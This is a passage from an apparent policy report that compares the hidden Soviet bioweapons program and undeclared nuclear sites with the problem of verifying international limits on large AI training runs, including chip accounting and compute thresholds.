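Because the weapons were secret, they could not deter anyone. Secrecy also left the leadership badly informed, since officials used to deceiving foreigners deceived the Politburo as well.

Estimates of the program's size depend on what the author counts. Ken Alibek (born Kanatjan Alibekov), Biopreparat's deputy director until 1992, describes in *Biohazard* more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan, with Biopreparat at their centre. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, but he includes those of the ministries of defence, agriculture and health as well as Biopreparat's. Published estimates of Biopreparat's own staff range from about 30,000 to 40,000, and Alibek put the whole program at about 60,000. Spending is harder to establish. Alibek's figure of close to a billion dollars for 1990 relies on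 his memory and on a conversion from roubles, which had no real market price.

The Soviet Union kept at least seven or eight plants in reserve, which together could have begun making thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order to prepare for war. The plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan had an estimated capacity of 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. The weapons themselves were less impressive. By 1990 the army had tested 13 agents, but its stockpiles still held strains that had not been genetically modified. Leitenberg found no evidence of a germ warhead for an intercontinental missile, though other writers had reported one. Soviet bombers carrying these weapons could not have reached any part of the United States except Alaska.

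### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, maintenance workers at Compound 19, a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk, failed to replace a filter in a vent of an anthrax plant. Spores escaped into the air, and at least 68 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which was believable because anthrax occurs naturally in the region's livestock.

The first foreign report appeared six months later, in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) collects the declassified American files on what followed. Analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted communications from that spring. They had needed a rumour to know where to look. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19 and of a visit to the city by the defence minister. In October 1979 the CIA still thought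 it had too little evidence to blame an illegal store of weapons. By 1980 its analysts called the case circumstantial but "compelling".

Some scientists disagreed. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against germ weapons, to examine its evidence, and he was sceptical. Much of the evidence was second-hand stories from Soviet doctors. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. The deaths had continued for nearly two months, which seemed too long for a single cloud of spores, so US analysts had to suppose that people who died later had eaten infected meat. In 1988 Soviet scientists brought autopsy data to meetings that Meselson had arranged in the United States. He called their explanation plausible and told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported it.

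The argument ended only when Russia let Meselson and his colleagues into the city, in 1992 and again in 1993. Autopsy slides showed damage typical of inhaled anthrax. Studies from the 1950s resolved the question of timing by showing that inhaled spores can take weeks to make someone ill. The best evidence was a map in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson and colleagues, 1994), which showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military site to the southern edge of the city. Bad meat sold in markets would not have produced that pattern. Farther south, livestock had died along the same line, and the wind had blown in that direction shortly before the outbreak.

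The amount of anthrax that escaped remained in dispute. Meselson's team estimated between a few milligrams and a gram, an amount that could have come from permitted work on vaccines. American weapons specialists argued that pounds had escaped, which would have meant illegal production, and Alibek later confirmed that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale. Whether a laboratory violated the treaty depended on its purpose, so even proof that the spores came from a military site did not prove a violation.

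After the accident, the army moved production from Sverdlovsk to Stepnogorsk, where scientists developed a strain three times as deadly. The American accusations did not stop the program, and the Soviet government kept denying them.

### Defectors, visits and a failed agreement

The United States had formally accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention by 1984, but it did not know how large the program was until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's leading institutes, described a network working on genetically engineered germs. His account went far beyond what the Reagan administration had alleged.

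*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) presents Kremlin papers from the months after the defection, when officials expected difficult questions. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and exchanging some information about biological research. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected within days, arguing that any exchange would contradict the Soviet Union's claims that it had never had such weapons. The Foreign Ministry withdrew the proposal the next day.

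On 14 May 1990 the American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, sent President Mikhail Gorbachev a misleading account of the program. Hoffman considers Gorbachev's earlier role unclear. Leitenberg states more firmly that Gorbachev knew of the illegal program and repeatedly denied it to Western leaders, though he adds that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev too. In August Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the US secretary of state, "We have no biological weapons."

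Western leaders and diplomats raised the matter privately with Gorbachev or Shevardnadze as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. They kept it private because they were also negotiating with Gorbachev over Germany and nuclear arms. The public did not learn Pasechnik's name until 1994. The two governments had good evidence of a violation, but they were unwilling to risk their other business with Moscow over it.

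Their pressure did win one concession, a round of visits to Biopreparat sites in January 1991. The American and British experts had Pasechnik's information to guide them. David Kelly, a British microbiologist on the team, later said that a laboratory worker in Siberia had mentioned work on smallpox. Only two laboratories in the world, one in Moscow and one in Atlanta, were officially allowed to keep the virus. The hosts denied everything, and the visitors left more suspicious than they had arrived. Soviet experts made a return visit to American sites that December. Alibek was among them, and he has said the visit convinced him that there was no American program. He left for the United States in 1992 and, as a former senior official of Biopreparat, described how it worked.

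The denials broke down once Boris Yeltsin led an independent Russia. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak and believed that the KGB and the army had lied to him about it. He told President George Bush in February 1992 that the American accusations were right, and in April he banned the program by decree. But the officers who had run it kept their jobs. After more defections, the American and British governments concluded that work was continuing.

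Russia, the United States and Britain then signed a Trilateral Statement in September 1992, in which Russia promised access to its military biological sites. Talks over the details ran from 1993 to 1996 and collapsed, and no foreign inspector has entered the three main military laboratories. The civilian side went much better because American and European programs paid to convert Biopreparat and agriculture ministry institutes to peaceful work, and the foreigners who came with the money could see what the laboratories were doing. Zilinskas reports that after Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia withdrew Yeltsin's admission and has claimed ever since that the Soviet program was purely defensive.

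In its annual arms control compliance report, the State Department (2025) assesses that Russia still has an offensive program, having "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet one. It cites continuing renovation at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad, formerly the Soviet army's centre for weaponizing viruses, and Russia's yearly declarations of "nothing new to declare". These signs are weak on their own, because a secretive defensive laboratory would also renovate its buildings. The US government may have better evidence that is classified.

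Outsiders still have no reliable way to find out whether a Russian laboratory is doing weapons work. In October 2026, *Russia says lab worker didn't die of plague* (Young, 2026) reported that the World Health Organization was seeking the cause of a Russian plague researcher's fatal pneumonia and wanted to know why the authorities had at first monitored nearly 200 of her contacts. Russia denied that there had been a laboratory accident. The State Department formally complained to Russia and asked for more information (ABC News, *US issues formal complaint to Russia over response to suspected death*, 2026). No public evidence links the death to weapons, but neither the WHO nor the State Department could send inspectors to the laboratory.

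### What the Soviet case proves

Biopreparat is strong evidence that a government will sign a treaty and break it with a program of tens of thousands of employees while its diplomats defend the treaty in public. The Soviet leadership was preparing to expand the program while it negotiated the text. A state's signature is therefore poor evidence that it intends to comply.

The case also shows how much intelligence agencies can miss. Biopreparat operated for sixteen years before Pasechnik described it. American analysts had satellites, intercepts, emigrants' stories and an outbreak in Sverdlovsk that killed dozens of people. They were right that the Soviet Union was cheating and right about the source of the spores, but they underestimated the program's size and how much of it operated under civilian cover.

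The convention provided for no inspections, so the Soviet case does not show that inspections fail. Members negotiated over an inspection protocol from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. The closest thing to a test came in 1991, when foreign visitors with a defector's guidance and limited access found enough to confirm their suspicions. That is mildly encouraging, though the visitors already knew which institutes to ask for. States that cheated under regular nuclear inspections are better evidence of what inspectors miss.

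### Germ factories and data centers

A hidden AI project would share Biopreparat's main advantage, which was that legal and illegal work look alike from the outside. A government could run the project through a nominally private cloud company with real customers, much as Biopreparat sold real medicines. Managers could tell staff that they were working on a permitted model or on defensive research, and most would have no way to check.

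State B's AI project would differ from the Soviet program in its supplies. Many countries could make fermenters, and the Soviet Union grew its own germs, so no foreign supplier had a record of the whole program. State B's chips would probably come from TSMC and leave records abroad.

A data center also needs far more electricity than a germ plant, which uses power like any other factory. At 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, State B's cluster would draw about 14 megawatts day and night, about as much as 11,000 American homes, and nearly all of it would leave the building as heat. The Soviet reserve plants did not have to produce weapons in peacetime, but a cluster has to run for weeks to produce a forbidden model.

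Other differences make the AI project easier to hide. The Soviet army tested its weapons in the open air on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea, but a developer can test a model inside the building where it was trained. The finished model is a file, so State B can copy it elsewhere and return the chips to ordinary work. Inspectors who arrive a month late may then find nothing wrong.

An accident like the one at Sverdlovsk is also unlikely to expose a covert data center. The anthrax leak drew attention to Compound 19 because it killed people in a line downwind, whereas a faulty filter in a data center harms nobody outside. State A would therefore have to rely more heavily on defectors like Pasechnik, and there would be fewer potential defectors because a cluster of 10,000 chips needs far fewer employees than Biopreparat had.

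## How were undeclared nuclear sites hidden, and how were they found?

Several states cheated on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty while inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were regularly visiting them. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while members of the treaty. South Korea and Yugoslavia did not get far, but Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Syria and Iran built facilities that they hid from inspectors.

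### Safeguards before 1991

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the type that sustains an explosive chain reaction. An enrichment plant raises that share, to about 90% for most weapons. Plutonium forms in the fuel of a working reactor, and a reprocessing plant separates it chemically. Making either material is harder than designing the bomb, so the IAEA concentrates on tracking uranium and plutonium.

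Each state without nuclear weapons had to list its nuclear facilities and keep accounts of the material in them. Inspectors checked the accounts plant by plant with a simple sum:

unaccounted material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

A plant that begins the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships out 30 kg should have 90 kg left. If inspectors measure 82 kg, then 8 kg is missing, which is the amount the agency treats as enough for one bomb. For highly enriched uranium the figure is 25 kg of uranium-235. According to Baker, critics think a state could build a bomb with half or even an eighth of these amounts. Inspectors visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon, and between visits they rely on seals and cameras.

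Nuclear material accounting only covers material that is already in the accounts. If a state mines its own uranium and enriches it in a building it never declared, the accounts at every declared plant will still balance. The International Atomic Energy Agency could request a "special inspection" at undeclared locations, but before 1991 it had not used this power to look for hidden sites.

Baker collects several explanations for this gap. The negotiators may have expected national intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, thought that most states could not build a complete secret supply chain, or considered wide-ranging searches politically impossible. Baker warns that the experts who offer these explanations give little evidence for them.

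### Iraq, to 1991

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, before it started operating. From about 1982, Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium instead. Their main method used calutrons, machines with huge magnets that separate uranium-235 from the slightly heavier uranium-238. American engineers had enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb this way and then dropped the method as too expensive, so few Western analysts expected anyone to revive it.

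Much of the early work took place at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research center near Baghdad that IAEA inspectors visited about twice a year. They came to check the fuel of Iraq's declared research reactors and found it in place every time. The calutrons were in other buildings there that inspectors had no routine right to enter. Iraq later began building production plants at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also started a crash plan to extract highly enriched uranium from the inspected reactor fuel and make a single bomb before the inspectors could react. The Gulf War interrupted the plan, and Iraq admitted it only in 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Baker finds that no state has tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from a facility under these safeguards. The crash plan is the closest any state is known to have come.

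The war exposed the enrichment program. A UN Security Council resolution in April 1991 gave inspectors far wider rights in Iraq than they had anywhere else, and a defector and American satellite photographs helped them decide where to look. In June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying away calutron parts while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the program the next month. It had made only a few grams of weapon-usable material, and the inspectors went on to destroy the equipment. (Whether Iraq had restarted by 2002 and 2003 is a separate question, about searches that find nothing.)

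### North Korea, from 1992

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. That May it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single test two years earlier. The inspectors could check the date because plutonium contains a natural clock. One of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows how long ago someone separated the plutonium:

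age in years ≈ 20.6 × ln(1 + americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241)

A ratio of 0.05 means the plutonium is about one year old, 0.10 means two years and 0.16 means three. Plutonium separated in a single test should all be the same age. The traces from Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex, had several ages, which pointed to repeated separations between 1989 and 1991. The declaration was false, but the samples could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to a few grams or enough for a bomb or two.

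American satellite images suggested that North Korea had disguised two waste stores at Yongbyon. The waste would have helped inspectors work out how much plutonium the country had produced. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, and the following month it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the reactor but postponed the inspection. The deal collapsed after October 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment program. North Korea left the treaty in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006, fourteen years after inspectors had found that its declaration was false.

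Outsiders first saw a North Korean enrichment plant in November 2010, when North Korea showed a group of visitors a hall of about 2,000 centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. The hall was in an old fuel factory at Yongbyon that inspectors had known well until North Korea expelled them in April 2009. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who was in the group, doubted that anyone could have installed so many machines in the nineteen months since then without earlier practice at another site.

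North Korea no longer hides its weapons, but outsiders still have to work out what it builds. In September 2026 the IAEA described a new enrichment building at Yongbyon with room for up to 28 cascades (linked groups of centrifuges), according to Reuters' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). An enlarged annex at Kangson, another enrichment site, had begun operating. In November the agency said the exterior of an extension to the older Yongbyon plant had been complete since late October (AFP's *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete*, 2026).

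The agency has to rely on satellite images and open sources, including photographs from North Korean state media. Private analysts can do the same. The research service NK Pro had reported the extension in September, according to *UN watchdog voices ‘serious concern’ over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site* (Zwirko, 2026). All this work took place at or near sites that analysts were already watching, so detecting it is weak evidence that satellites would reveal an unknown site.

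### The Additional Protocol

The discovery in Iraq embarrassed the IAEA and its members into looking for undeclared sites. The agency first used powers it had neglected, such as demanding the designs of new plants earlier and swabbing surfaces for traces of nuclear material. In May 1997 its Board of Governors, a body of 35 states, approved the Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider rights in any state that accepts it.

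Under the protocol, a state has to declare its nuclear material and also its uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, closed plants and every building on a nuclear site. A hall like the one at Tuwaitha would now have to be declared. A false declaration is harder to maintain because it has to agree with more facts that outsiders can check.

Inspectors can visit the listed places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to go anywhere else in the country, but there they must start by taking environmental samples, and they may look around and use other instruments only if the samples leave a question open. A state that says it cannot provide access has to make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the agency in another way.

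Environmental sampling works because enrichment plants always leak tiny amounts of uranium gas, which reacts with moisture in the air and settles as dust. An inspector wipes a wall or a machine with a cloth, and a laboratory picks out particles about a thousandth of a millimeter across and measures how much uranium-235 each one contains. A particle enriched to 60% cannot have come from a plant that only made 4% reactor fuel. The particles can survive repainting and years of disuse.

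The protocol also allows the agency to judge a state as a whole. In a state with only the older agreement, the IAEA can conclude that the *declared* material stayed in peaceful use. If the state has also accepted the protocol, and inspectors find no sign of undeclared material or activities, the agency can reach the "broader conclusion" that *all* the state's nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. Reaching this conclusion takes time. For 2021, the agency was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states with both agreements, Baker reports.

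### Libya, to 2003

Libya decided in 1995 to revive its nuclear work, and from 1997 it bought centrifuges from the smuggling network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. It ordered parts for 10,000 advanced centrifuges and obtained drawings for a bomb. Throughout this period, IAEA inspectors checked the declared research reactor at Tajura, near Tripoli.

American and British intelligence had informants among Khan's suppliers. Libya opened secret talks with the two governments in March 2003, and that October they had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted and searched. On 19 December Libya announced that it was giving up its nuclear weapons program, and the United States flew much of the equipment out of the country. Historians still disagree about how much the seizure, the invasion of Iraq and Libya's wish to escape sanctions each influenced the decision. Libya had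 run a few small groups of centrifuges but was years away from building a bomb.

### Syria, 2007 to 2026

From about 2001, Syria built a reactor in the desert at Dair Alzour with North Korean help. Builders surrounded it with extra walls and a false roof so that it looked like an ordinary industrial building from above. Israeli intelligence obtained photographs of the interior, and Israel bombed the site in September 2007. The IAEA did not receive the evidence until the United States briefed it in April 2008.

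Syria let inspectors visit the site once, that June, after it had removed the ruins. Swabs still picked up particles of processed uranium, which Syria blamed on Israeli munitions. Syria then obstructed the investigation for years, and in 2011 the Board declared it in breach of its obligations (Davenport, 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). Inspectors finally sampled three connected locations in 2024 and found many particles of processed uranium at one of them (Arms Control Association, 2025).

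After rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad at the end of 2024, Syria's new government wrote to the IAEA on 17 July 2026 about a hidden store and invited inspectors to see it. *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that they had to tear down walls to reach the material. *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026) puts the total at about 73 metric tons of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods, and adds that Syria had made the reactor's fuel itself. The IAEA counts 10 tons of natural uranium as the starting point for one bomb. The store held about seven times that amount, but Syria would have needed a working reactor and a reprocessing plant to make bombs from it.

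Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said that the Syrian reactor had been almost complete and that Syria's former government had very possibly set off explosions to hinder investigators (Al-Monitor, 2026). On 9 September the IAEA's Board ended Syria's non-compliance by consensus (Murphy, 2026).

Foreign governments may have had a good idea of where the fuel was. Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) reported that Israel and the United States had watched a place called "Site 99" for two years, and that Israeli officials said Assad had kept reactor material there. Even so, inspectors could not get to the reactor's fuel for almost nineteen years after the bombing made it clear that the fuel must exist.

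### Iran, 2002 to 2026

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed that Iran was building a large enrichment plant at Natanz. Building it in secret did not necessarily break the rules, since Iran's agreement at the time required it to report a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. But Iran had been working on centrifuges since 1985 and had tested some with undeclared uranium at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran. It renovated the workshop before letting inspectors take samples in August 2003. The inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium, and two months later Iran admitted the tests.

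By then the IAEA had changed its reporting rule to require states to provide designs for a nuclear facility as soon as they decided to build it. Iran accepted this in 2003 and stopped complying in 2007. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed a second Iranian enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, which their intelligence agencies had been watching for some time. Iran had written to the IAEA about the plant a few days earlier, probably because it knew the announcement was coming. Fordow was to hold about 3,000 centrifuges, far too few to fuel a power station but enough to enrich roughly one bomb's worth of uranium a year.

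The sites behind the Board's 2025 finding date from the same period as Natanz or earlier. After tips from member states, inspectors visited Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad in 2019 and 2020 and took samples there (The National, 2025).

Inspectors found uranium particles at Turquzabad that Iran has never credibly explained. Israel had publicly identified the site in 2018, months after its agents stole an archive of nuclear documents from Tehran.

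The IAEA Board's resolution of 12 June 2025, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, endorses the agency's conclusion that Varamin, Turquzabad and Lavisan-Shian belonged to an undeclared program that ran until the early 2000s. Iran kept leftover material or contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 until 2018, then moved it, and nobody outside Iran knows where. The Board complained that Iran had cleaned up sites and given inaccurate explanations. It had no proof that Iran had diverted nuclear material, but found Iran in breach because Iran had failed to cooperate and the agency could not rule out a diversion.

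Nineteen of the 35 members voted for the resolution, three voted against and eleven abstained, according to DW. Iran responded by announcing another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined the bombing later that month. Iran has still not let anyone check the plant. By November 2026 the agency did not know its exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

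The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating, but it also left inspectors unable to account for Iran's uranium. Just before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs by the agency's standard if Iran enriched it further. Grossi said in March 2026 that the agency believed much of it was in tunnels at Isfahan, but no inspector has confirmed this.

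Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections after the IAEA Board passed another resolution criticizing Iran in November 2025 (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025). Iran says routine inspections are "materially impracticable" while it is under attack (Press TV, *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression*, 2026). At the Board's November 2026 meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no technical reason prevents access. In the preceding quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

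### Who found the hidden sites

The table gives the year each activity became known to the IAEA or the public. Intelligence agencies sometimes knew earlier, and several starting dates are approximate.

| Hidden activity | Began | Came to light | Years hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq: enrichment | about 1982 | 1991 | 9 | Defeat in war, then a defector, satellites and inspectors |
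| North Korea: undeclared plutonium | 1989 | 1992 | 3 | Inspectors' samples |
| North Korea: enrichment | late 1990s | 2002 | about 4 | US intelligence; North Korea showed visitors a plant in 2010 |
| Libya: centrifuges | 1995 | 2003 | 8 | Intelligence on suppliers, then Libya's admission |
| Syria: reactor | about 2001 | 2007 | 6 | Israeli intelligence |
| Syria: reactor fuel | by about 2007 | 2026 | about 19 | A new Syrian government |
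| Iran: centrifuges, including Natanz | 1985 | 2002 | 17 | An exile group |
| Iran: Fordow | about 2006 | 2009 | 3 | Western intelligence |
| Iran: Varamin | about 1999 | about 2019 | 20 | Tips from states, then inspectors' samples |
| Iran: Turquzabad | 2009 | 2018 | 9 | Israeli intelligence, then inspectors' samples |

Inspectors made the first discovery in only one case, North Korea, while checking a declaration about a site they could enter. In every other case, the first lead came from intelligence agencies, defectors, exiles or the governments themselves. Baker concludes that tips from national intelligence agencies appear irreplaceable.

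Inspectors were much better at confirming suspicions than at finding undeclared sites on their own. A foreign government's accusation is easy to dismiss as propaganda, particularly when the accuser will not reveal its sources, but other states can examine the particles that inspectors collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth. Inspectors need to know where to take samples, though, and governments shared tips when it suited them. Israel, for example, bombed Syria's reactor without first telling the IAEA about it.

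As far as anyone knows, none of the five states had a bomb when outsiders first exposed its secret work, and only North Korea has built one since. That is a good record, but largely because nuclear programs are slow. Seven of the ten activities in the table stayed secret for six years or more. If a bomb had taken two years to make, most of these discoveries would have come too late. North Korea also shows that early detection is not enough if no one is willing or able to stop the program.

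### The programs missing from the table

A list of discovered programs cannot include any that remain secret, so it makes detection look faster and more reliable than it is. Suppose ten states each built a hidden site in 2010 and outsiders had found five of them by 2020. A table drawn up that year would show five sites, all hidden for ten years or less, and give no sign of the other five. The real table has the same problem, since a 2025 version would have left out Syria's fuel store, which had by then been secret for about eighteen years.

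Baker gives two reasons to think that few programs are missing. States want nuclear weapons partly for deterrence and prestige, so those that succeed usually have a motive to announce it. Secrets also tend to come out when governments change, as they did in South Africa, which revealed in 1993 that it had built and dismantled six bombs. These are decent arguments about finished weapons, but they are weaker for programs that a state quietly abandoned or paused halfway. The second is also little evidence about governments that have stayed in power.

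Baker finds no known major failure of the Additional Protocol in states that accepted it, but describes it as nearly untested against secret weapons work. A government planning such work can decline to sign. North Korea never accepted the protocol, Syria had not brought it into force when it built the reactor, and Iran applied it for a few years at a time and then stopped. The lack of known failures is probably due partly to the protocol deterring cheating and partly to likely cheats staying out of it, but the cases do not show how much each contributes.

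### Nuclear tools for AI inspectors

Environmental sampling has no equivalent for AI. If State B removed the chips from its factory and repainted the walls, swabs would not show that the chips had been there or when they had last run. By contrast, months or years after the machines were removed from Kalaye Electric, inspectors proved what had happened there. Inspectors of AI sites would have to arrive while the chips were still there, or rely on witnesses and on records such as electricity bills.

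They would also have less time. State B's 10,000 chips could pass the cap in 33 days, whereas Fordow, one of the quickest discoveries in the table, stayed secret for about three years. State B also needs time to gather the chips and prepare the building, so outsiders have more than 33 days to notice something. But an AI agreement could not count on the long delays that made late discoveries tolerable in Iraq and Libya.

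Chip accounting could start from the records of foreign manufacturers, whereas nuclear inspectors often had no such records. Iraq, for example, extracted uranium from its own phosphate deposits, and no one abroad had a record of how much. Libya's case is encouraging because intelligence agencies learned about its program by watching its suppliers.

The Additional Protocol's wider declarations would work well in an AI agreement. State B could have to report its purchases of networking equipment, large transformers and cooling plant as well as its data centers, which would give State A more chances to catch an inconsistency. The dispute over Natanz shows that the reporting deadline matters too. If B had to report a data center only when it switched on the chips, it could legally build one in secret and be weeks from having a forbidden model when it told A. Requiring B to report the decision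 to build would make the secret construction itself a violation.

Access to unlisted places would also help, but 24 hours' notice works better for finding uranium dust than for finding computers, which can be trucked away. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, so B's whole cluster weighs around 160 tons, which a modest convoy could carry. Dismantling it in a day would be difficult, and the power and cooling equipment would be harder to remove, but inspectors could not be sure of finding the chips. They would need to give shorter notice than nuclear inspectors do, or monitor the exits by satellite.

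The legal approach in the Iranian finding does not depend on the physics of nuclear material, so an AI agreement could also treat persistent refusal to answer questions or admit inspectors as a breach. State A would then not have to prove what the chips had computed. This works only if the other parties are prepared to act on a refusal, which states did not manage to do effectively with North Korea.

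Iran also illustrates a danger of using military force to enforce an agreement. Before the June 2025 strikes, the IAEA could estimate Iran's stock of its most enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram. Eighteen months later, it could not locate the material. Similarly, an attack on State B's declared data centers might destroy most of its chips but leave State A not knowing where the rest were.

Baker is cautiously optimistic that states could verify rules on large-scale AI training, provided they first develop ways to check chips without exposing secrets and set up a limited inspection system that they can strengthen later. The nuclear system was hard to strengthen because states had to accept the Additional Protocol one by one, and decades later many still have not. An AI agreement could avoid this by letting its technical body tighten the checks without new ratifications. Baker acknowledges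 that the nuclear negotiators worried governments could use the same flexibility to weaken the checks. An AI treaty might therefore need to make the checks easier to tighten than to loosen.

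## How much hidden computing power would matter?

The International Atomic Energy Agency defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material as roughly the amount with which a state might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in processing. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for uranium-235. The figures determine how precisely inspectors have to measure, and the physics behind them never changes.

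Negotiators of an AI agreement would need a similar number. If inspectors count State B's chips and find 300 missing, or 30,000, State A has to know whether the gap is a clerical error or an emergency. A figure for chips would be harder to set than the nuclear one. A bomb uses up its plutonium, but a chip goes on computing for years, so a state with a tenth of the chips can do the same work by taking ten times as long. Any significant quantity of chips therefore has to specify a period of time. It also depends on which AI capabilities the parties fear and on training methods, which keep improving.

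### Thresholds in the proposed agreements

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements or for ways to verify them. They want inspectors to monitor every group of chips that could exceed an agreement's compute threshold. Only four of the eight proposals contain numbers: the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2025), and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025).

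| Proposal | Largest training run allowed | Fastest cluster allowed | Licensing or monitoring starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | no limit given | 10^22 FLOP, or more than 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no limit given | no level given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second (10,000 H100e) | 10^25 FLOP, or 100 H100e |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second (100,000 H100e) | 10^25 FLOP, or 1,000 H100e |

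The highest proposed threshold for banning training runs is 1,000 times the lowest. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to repeat that run, while Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would in principle license runs 250 times as large. Nobody yet knows how large a training run has to be to become dangerous, so choosing a threshold is largely a matter of deciding how much safety margin to leave.

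Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre also propose limiting the speed of a cluster, which can matter more than the limit on the total FLOP in a training run. A cluster at the speed limit in *A Narrow Path* would need about eight years to reach the training limit. A speed limit helps inspectors because they can count the chips in a building before training starts, but can add up a run's FLOP only during or after it.

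### How long a forbidden run would take

Suppose a hidden cluster achieves 40% of its top speed, slightly more than the 35% in the earlier examples. Then

time in seconds = size of the run in FLOP ÷ (number of H100e × 10^15 × 0.4).

A thousand H100e perform 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second, so they reach 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days. State B's 10,000 H100e would perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. The table applies the formula to other cases.

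| Hidden chips (H100e) | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |
| 500,000 | 1.4 hours | 14 hours | 58 days |

The top row helps explain why Scher and colleagues begin monitoring at 16 H100s. Sixteen chips would need five years to break the 10^24 ban, and by then they would be old and the model probably obsolete.

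If State A decides that a hidden run longer than a year would not be worth the trouble, the formula gives a significant quantity of about 80 H100e for a ban at 10^24 FLOP, 800 for one at 10^25 and 80,000 for one at 10^27. Eighty H100e fit in ten servers. Satellites probably begin to miss data centers below about 10,000 H100e, so a state could break either of the two stricter bans from a building that nobody would notice, but would need a large site to break the loosest.

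These times cover only the final training run. A developer also uses computing power on failed experiments and on running the finished model. A state could skip most of the experiments if it only wanted to repeat a published training method, but not if it wanted to get ahead of everyone else.

### The covert project in Plan A

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* considers how long a covert project would need to gain a decisive advantage. The group expects that without a deal someone would build superintelligence in 2030. Its Plan A, which it presents as a recommendation and not a prediction, delays this to 2040. In a branch where China cheats, the group assumes a covert project with about 500,000 H100e, at a time when the world has about 200 million. Such a project could pass every threshold in the proposals within two months, but the group estimates that it would need more than a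 decade to reach a decisive advantage.

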